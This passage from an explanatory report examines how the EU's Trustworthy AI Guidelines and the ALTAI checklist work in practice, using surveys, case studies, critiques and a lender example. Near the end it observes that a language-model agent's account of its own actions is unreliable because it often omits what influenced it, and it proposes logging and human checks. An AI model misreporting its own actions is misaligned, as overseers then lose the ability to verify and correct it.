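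The European Commission replied that drafting requires technical expertise from industry, and that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude companies that provide AI. It also cited a March 2025 survey of the committee, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the members. Consumer, trade union, small business and environmental organisations follow the work. The consumer organisation has experts in every working group, and the small business organisation leads the group on risk and quality management.

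The survey does not settle the question of balance. Its results are on an internal platform, the combined category mixes very different groups, and an "independent" expert may have industry clients. The number of experts is also a poor guide to who has time to draft text and attend every meeting. The Commission has no official figures on the experts' affiliations.

The dispute over documents is partly legal. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes are different because a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. This is legally correct, but the experts make the important choices while drafting. The European Ombudsman noted in a letter of April 2026, published with *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency,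 inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court had not ruled on access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, since the Commission monitors the standards bodies, reviews the substance of their standards before approving them and is working to increase civil society's participation. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press for more transparent procedures and made a series of suggestions. The decision does not establish that the committee is balanced, and the suggestions do not oblige CEN and CENELEC to publish anything. Debt advisers and applicants' groups can still comment on each draft through their national standards body during its public enquiry, if they hear about it in time.

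## What happens when organisations apply the guidelines

Until the AI Act's high-risk duties apply in December 2027, companies decide largely for themselves how much of the Guidelines to follow. Researchers have studied what companies do mainly by asking developers, and know much less about whether a tool such as ALTAI leads to better systems.

### Problems that developers find but do not fix

Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in practice*, asked 34 practitioners the same questions, 23 in a survey and 11 in interviews. They based their definitions of transparency, fairness, security and privacy on the Guidelines, and used the results to design POLARIS.

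Participants had dealt with privacy most often (20 of 34) and with fairness least often (13). When asked what had happened after they found a problem, 12 said their team had dealt with it, five said a third party had, and the other 17 had not fixed it. Of the 12 people who described obstacles, seven named a lack of time and six an expected loss of performance, such as lower accuracy. Nobody said their team had no idea how to solve the problem.

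It is unclear who these twelve people were. *Trustworthy AI in practice* presents them as people who left a problem unsolved, but Baldassarre and colleagues' paper on POLARIS gives the same percentages for obstacles faced by people who tried to solve one. Twelve is also the number of people whose team had dealt with a problem, so their answers may not explain the 17 unfixed problems. If the answers do explain them, developers need time and authority more than further guidance. For example, a programmer at the lender who knows that an input rule is wrong needs someone who can postpone the release.

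The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and looked for people with some knowledge of trustworthy AI, so companies in general may do worse. But 19 of the 34 said no more than 30% of their AI projects had gone into production, so some of the unfixed problems may never have affected anyone. Even in a random sample of this size, a result of 50% would be compatible with a true share between a third and two thirds. The interview themes are even less reliable. Two researchers sorted the comments separately and reached an agreement score of only 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, then settled their differences by discussion.

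The survey shows what developers want from a framework. For example, 92% saw value in best practices that guide a team through the whole life cycle. The survey does not show whether POLARIS provides what they want, and Baldassarre and colleagues still planned to validate POLARIS on more case studies when they described it.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Before 2023, developers who tested for fairness or documented their models often did so on their own initiative. More recent studies describe established procedures, specialised jobs and, at some companies, performance targets that include documentation. But more than 120 of the studies found that practitioners lacked the expertise for this work.

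That seems to contradict the survey, in which nobody blamed a lack of ideas. But developers may overestimate what they know. In one of the reviewed studies, many practitioners applied all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify their model. Someone who works this way would probably not report a lack of knowledge.

### Experience with ALTAI

Gavornik and colleagues guided teams through ALTAI assessments of systems that included facial recognition and social media post analysis. They often found that ALTAI's general privacy questions did not help teams identify specific problems with their data. For example, people may have accepted the use of public web pages as training data a few years ago but object to it now. The researchers therefore mapped where the data came from and where it went. At the lender, such a map would show the program that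 turns payslips into a "yes" or "no", and someone might then ask how it treats a month without a payslip.

ALTAI's recommendations were also too general. For example, advice to establish mechanisms that ensure fairness does not specify what a team should build. The researchers found the questions more useful for starting a discussion that ended with their risk table. They drew their conclusions from real projects but do not report how many teams took part or whether the systems improved.

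Radclyffe and colleagues reviewed the tool without collecting data from its users. They consider it a major step beyond lists of principles, because its questions cover an organisation's actual procedures and give the organisation a place to start. Their main criticism is that it applies the same standard to every organisation and system. A start-up's first experiment can get a discouraging score even when that score is appropriate for its stage, and a program that allocates aeroplane seats is assessed with the same questions as one that controls the flight.

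They recommend that public bodies insist on ALTAI for their own AI projects, and that companies gain experience with it before the law requires something similar. They also want independent assessors and a rating scheme that lets companies compare themselves with their peers, as car safety ratings do. Peer comparison would help a lender see what is achievable, but it could also make a poor standard look acceptable. If most lenders send refusal letters that nobody understands, a lender that does the same could still get an average score.

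Other organisations continue to build on ALTAI, using it as a structure to which specialists add content. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework from October, sorts technical and organisational measures by ALTAI requirement. *Testing the applicability of a governance checklist*, a study of Italian universities, embeds ALTAI in theories of educational evaluation because ALTAI alone does not establish whether an automated exam validly tests what students have learned.

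### A prototype for outside assessment

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a process in which outsiders assess a system throughout its development. They drew on the US government's risk management framework and other tools rather than on the Guidelines, but their process addresses ALTAI's lack of an outside check.

The assessors first establish who is responsible for what at each stage, from the decision to use AI to monitoring after release. They then interview those people and collect data, code and documents. A table describes four levels of quality for each subject, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate levels for how the team worked and what resulted. For example, a team is lagging if it never considered how people do the task today. The final report gives the whole system one of four grades. The first grade means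 the assessors did not get enough access to judge the system.

The researchers tried the process on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents, which a large company had already shut down. The researchers interviewed four employees, one of whom said the business had pushed for the tool to show that the company was doing something with AI. There had been little evidence that the tool was feasible, and its designer said nobody had asked for it. The other system, still in testing, helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. Seven people took part. One of the system's users wanted to know how the model affected people seeking housing but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the system, and some knowledge had been lost along the way.

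These are serious problems, and questions about individual algorithms would probably have missed them. In both cases, an assessment before development began would have been more useful. The evidence is still preliminary:

- The researchers conducted both assessments themselves and used the first to develop the process.
- They did not collect data or performance results, so they tested only the part about how teams work.
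- They interviewed nobody in need of housing, and one user doubted that such people would understand the questions.

Six experts also commented on the process after a ten-minute presentation. Most found the process comprehensive, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment. The university centre that funded the research is sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, so tests by other groups would be useful.

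### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published a trial that compares teams using the Guidelines or ALTAI with similar teams working without them. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, of which only two included a controlled experiment and 106 used interviews.

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviews 37 publications that evaluate 27 tools for responsible AI. Most evaluations tested whether people found a tool easy to use, typically in small laboratory studies, and few tested whether it changed how they developed AI. A team could find ALTAI clear and pleasant to complete without changing the system it had planned to release.

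An early study, *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (Vakkuri and Kemell, 2019), comes closer to measuring an effect. It evaluated a decision method from business ethics and reports that the method made developers show more responsibility, even though they were not using it out of personal conviction. This is encouraging for managers who make such a method compulsory, but a responsible attitude does not guarantee a better system.

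In *Towards a process for Trustworthy AI systems development*, Braga plans a more direct test, a pilot project that compares work with and without a new process. Braga created the process by making about 100 changes to one widely used for data projects, including a new phase for monitoring after release. There are no results yet, and a single project could not separate the effect of the process from the skill of the team.

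Such trials are difficult because they need many teams. If a framework raised the share of teams that fix the problems they find from 50%, as in the survey, to 70%, researchers would need about 93 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An easier experiment would give every team the same fictional loan system with ten planted faults, let half of the teams use ALTAI, and count the faults each team finds. It would show whether ALTAI's questions help teams find faults, but not whether teams fix them under commercial pressure.

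### Are the principles too vague?

A principle can guide a design decision only if it rules out some options. Critics argue that the HLEG's principles rule out very little, so developers make the real decisions and can justify nearly any of them afterwards. The lender's two readings of "avoid unfair bias" support this view, since the same model passed one and failed the other.

In *RE-centric Recommendations for the Development of Trustworthy(er) Autonomous Systems*, Ronanki, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2023) compared major sets of AI guidelines with the draft AI Act and found that they use different terms and cover different principles. For example, the draft dealt with explainability in detail, while Japan's principles did not discuss it. Many frameworks for putting such principles into practice also lacked a systematic way to write requirements.

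*Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO about Australia's AI ethics principles, which are similar to the EU's. Some principles, such as environmental well-being, often remained general aims that nobody could verify. One interviewee felt good about a project to predict grass yields because it would benefit the environment, but this did not lead to a requirement for the software.

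Defenders can reply that a document for all AI systems has to be general. A limit on wrong explanations that suits home loans would make no sense for a car's brakes. The principles also rule out more than critics suggest. A lender that refuses applicants without a reason, and offers no way to contest the refusal, clearly violates explicability and fairness. The objection holds for the many choices between two defensible designs, where the lender needs its own requirements and pass marks. But it is a poor argument for abandoning the principles, because without them the lender might never have considered the applicant's side.

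### Do checklists change anything?

Writing a better answer usually takes less work than building a better system, so if both raise the score, a busy team will tend to write the better answer.

*Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes a system that estimates people's age from dental X-rays, which its developers assessed with ALTAI. Human agency and oversight got the lowest score, so they added a disclaimer affirming their respect for human autonomy. They also acknowledged the need to monitor the system's environmental effects and concluded that the other five requirements called for no changes. The disclaimer might improve the answers to some ALTAI questions, but it doesn't give anyone more control over an estimate.

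A system can also formally meet a requirement even when its users have little trust in it. In *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), an X-ray system met ALTAI's requirement on human agency because its screen told specialists that they were using AI and an explanation method. A separate measurement showed that the specialists had little trust in the diagnoses and explanations. The developers reasonably welcomed this result as proof that their evaluation could stop an unsuitable system, but it was the trust measurement that revealed the problem, not ALTAI.

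Sanderson and colleagues found that teams generally did a risk assessment once and then forgot about it, which does not work for systems that keep learning. Practitioners in the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed worried that documentation could become a compliance exercise.

However, the same review describes data scientists and product managers who adapted a fairness checklist to their product and made it part of their normal work. In earlier studies, such lists were rarely used in daily work. A checklist can therefore be useful if a team is willing to adapt it. The lender could require a link to a test result for every "yes", and record every change to the code, data or letters that the assessment led to. If several assessments in a row lead to no changes, either the system is very good or the assessment is ineffective. An outsider could find out which by planting a fault and checking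 whether the assessment leads the team to fix it.

### Can a company assess itself?

ALTAI has no pass mark, and organisations use it to assess their own work. Critics conclude that a good result is weak evidence that a system is trustworthy, since a careless team may rate itself more highly than a careful one that knows its weaknesses.

Self-assessment is cheap enough for a small lender, and people may admit problems more freely if only their own organisation sees the answers. The HLEG also never presented the list as proof of compliance. These are good reasons to use ALTAI internally, but they do not justify publishing its diagram in an advertisement or showing it to a supervisor.

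Radclyffe and colleagues suggest a more ambitious use for the scores. If an AI system fails, a company with a low score can say that it knew about the weakness and was working on it, while one with a high score can say that it did everything reasonably expected. They think this would protect trust in the industry. An applicant wrongly refused a loan might not be reassured by either statement. In the first, the lender admits that it used a system it knew was weak, and the second relies on a score that the lender gave itself.

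An outside assessor would reduce the conflict of interest, although a company that pays its assessor can still choose a lenient one. Outside assessors would also still need thresholds to compare the system with. Three of the experts interviewed by Kim and colleagues thought that differences in assessors' skills and judgements were among the possible causes of error. The lender could have two assessors grade the same documents separately. If they often disagree, it should define the grades more precisely before relying on them.

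### The charge of ethics washing

The HLEG member Thomas Metzinger called the process that produced the Guidelines "ethics washing". He argued that industry promotes ethical debates to distract the public and delay effective regulation. He based his criticism on the claims that companies had too much influence over the text and that voluntary ethics took the place of law.

There is good evidence for the first claim. Companies supplied nearly half of the group's members, and the final text contains no non-negotiable limits. The second claim looks weaker, because the EU did pass a law, the AI Act. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes the Guidelines as the backbone of the EU's approach to trustworthy AI. The Act also bans certain kinds of social scoring, one of the uses on which the group had failed to agree in 2018.

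Metzinger could answer that regulation was still delayed. More than five years passed between the Guidelines and the Act's entry into force, and lawmakers have since postponed most of the duties that matter to a refused applicant. But nobody knows whether the EU would have acted sooner without the Guidelines, and the preparatory work may even have made the law easier to write. Metzinger's charge was wrong as a prediction that ethics would replace regulation, but it still stands as a criticism of who wrote the Guidelines and what they left out.

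Individual companies can use the Guidelines in the same way. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, point out that an organisation can claim to be ethical on the basis of such principles without changing its practices or giving anyone else more power. Braga adds that confusing ethics with law can create a false sense of compliance. To guard against performative compliance, Kim and colleagues propose studying whether regularly publishing assessment reports would pressure companies. A lender that published its failed tests along with its principles would at least be harder to accuse of ethics washing.

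### Can compliance create trust?

Some philosophers object to the idea of trustworthy AI itself. To trust someone is to make yourself vulnerable and to expect honesty and goodwill in return. Software has no goodwill, so on this view people can rely on it but cannot trust it. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, the Guidelines instead assume that an AI system can itself be trusted.

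Amugongo and colleagues develop this objection using Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. They argue that trust grows out of long-term cooperation with a community, and that standards and audits alone cannot produce it. They also consider distrust a legitimate response from people who have experienced discrimination or surveillance, even if a system meets every formal requirement. Under their principles, developers should involve communities throughout a system's life. They illustrate these principles with cases from healthcare and education, but the cases do not show that the approach increases trust.

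The objection is convincing as a criticism of the name "trustworthy AI". The applicant depends on the lender's staff, who decide what to do with a score and whether to correct a mistake. Calling the model trustworthy can distract from their responsibility. The HLEG recognised part of this, since its requirements include redress and explanations of human decisions.

Compliance still matters, because a friendly lender with an unreliable model might win people's trust without deserving it. Tests, records and appeals cannot make an applicant trust the lender, but they can give her good reasons to. They also protect people who never trust the lender. The applicant with the missing October payslip got her loan because she checked the letter instead of believing it. The lender should therefore measure how many mistakes applicants find and how quickly it corrects them, rather than how much they trust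 its model.

### General-purpose models

The HLEG wrote its list for systems with a defined purpose that the developer knows. The supplier of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, does not know whether a customer will ask it to summarise a contract, write code or assess a loan applicant's letter. The table compares what the supplier of such a model and a lender using it could answer to five questions from ALTAI, given in shortened form.

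| ALTAI question | Supplier of the model | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Did you define the risks of each use case? | Only for uses it can foresee | Yes, for its own use |
| Can you trace which data led to a decision? | Can log requests, but can rarely link an answer to particular training data | Can store the documents and instructions it sent |
| Did you explain decisions to users? | Does not know what the customer decides | Can explain its own rules, but not the model's inner workings |
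| Is there a "stop" button? | Can withdraw the model from every customer | Can return to manual assessment |
| Can independent third parties audit the system? | Can give auditors access to the model | Can open only its own records |

Neither company alone can answer all five questions satisfactorily. The requirements still make sense for such models, but the HLEG provided no procedure for dividing them between companies.

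There is little evidence on how organisations deal with this. One expert interviewed by Kim and colleagues found their process less applicable to general-purpose systems. Three experts suggested changes for companies that use other companies' models, such as adding the role of an "integrator". Studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues report that generative AI has widened existing gaps in knowledge. Practitioners struggle to define a fair output when a model can produce almost any text and it is unclear which groups the text will affect. Designers also find it hard to make a system transparent when they do not understand the model inside it.

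The lender has to write the explanation requirement because only the lender knows who will receive the explanation and why they need it. If the lender builds a general-purpose model into its credit assessment, it will generally also count as the provider of the resulting system under the AI Act. Article 53 of the Act separately requires the model's supplier to provide documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it. This documentation can help the lender decide whether the model is suitable, but it does not explain why the model rejected a particular applicant's letter.

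In its contract with the supplier, the lender should ask for a fixed version of the model, notice before any change, and access to old versions for as long as it keeps its decision log. Without that access, it cannot meet its own requirement to recompute any score from the past three years. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. It could then choose a model it can download and store, or avoid using the language model to calculate the score.

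A deployer can still document a good deal about a model it cannot inspect. It can record the version, instructions, settings, input and output of every request, as well as the results of its own tests. Suppose the lender has the model assess 200 old letters twice and four answers differ between runs, which is the model's normal variation. After the supplier announces a minor update, the lender repeats the test and 14 answers differ from the first run. Chance alone would almost never produce such a large increase, so the update has changed how the model assesses letters. The lender does not know why, but it knows it must repeat its fairness tests before using the new version.

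These records describe what the model does, but not how it works. They may be enough for a tool that only extracts dates from a letter, but not for one that decides whether an applicant's reasons are convincing, because the lender could not give her the exact reason for the decision or reliably tell her what to change.

### Agents

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. The lender might use one to request missing documents, query the credit bureau, run the scoring model and draft the letter. If each of ten steps is correct 99% of the time and errors are independent, the agent completes all ten correctly in only about 90% of cases (0.99^10).

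The methods for explaining a score cover only one of these steps. If the agent decides that an applicant's file is complete and does not ask for her missing October bank statement, an attribution will correctly show that the lack of a stable income lowered her score, but not that the agent could have asked for the statement. An explanation of the refusal therefore has to include what the agent did, what it left out and which information it had at each point. The agent's own account is unreliable because language models often omit what influenced them, so the lender needs separate software to record whenever the agent opens a file, sends a message or uses another program.

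Some of the HLEG's technical advice suits agents better than it suits the lender's scoring model. The sense-plan-act cycle from robotics describes an agent fairly well. The lists of required and forbidden behaviour are also useful, because software can block an agent's actions without analysing its reasoning. The lender could prevent the agent from changing an input rule, contacting an employer or sending a refusal that no officer has confirmed.

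Human oversight is harder to arrange. With 40 applications a day and ten steps in each, an officer who had to approve every step would make 400 decisions a day and would soon approve steps without reading them. She should approve only the few steps that are difficult to reverse, such as refusing a loan, and review a random sample of the rest. The sample has to include files that the agent marked complete, because the log does not record questions the agent failed to ask.
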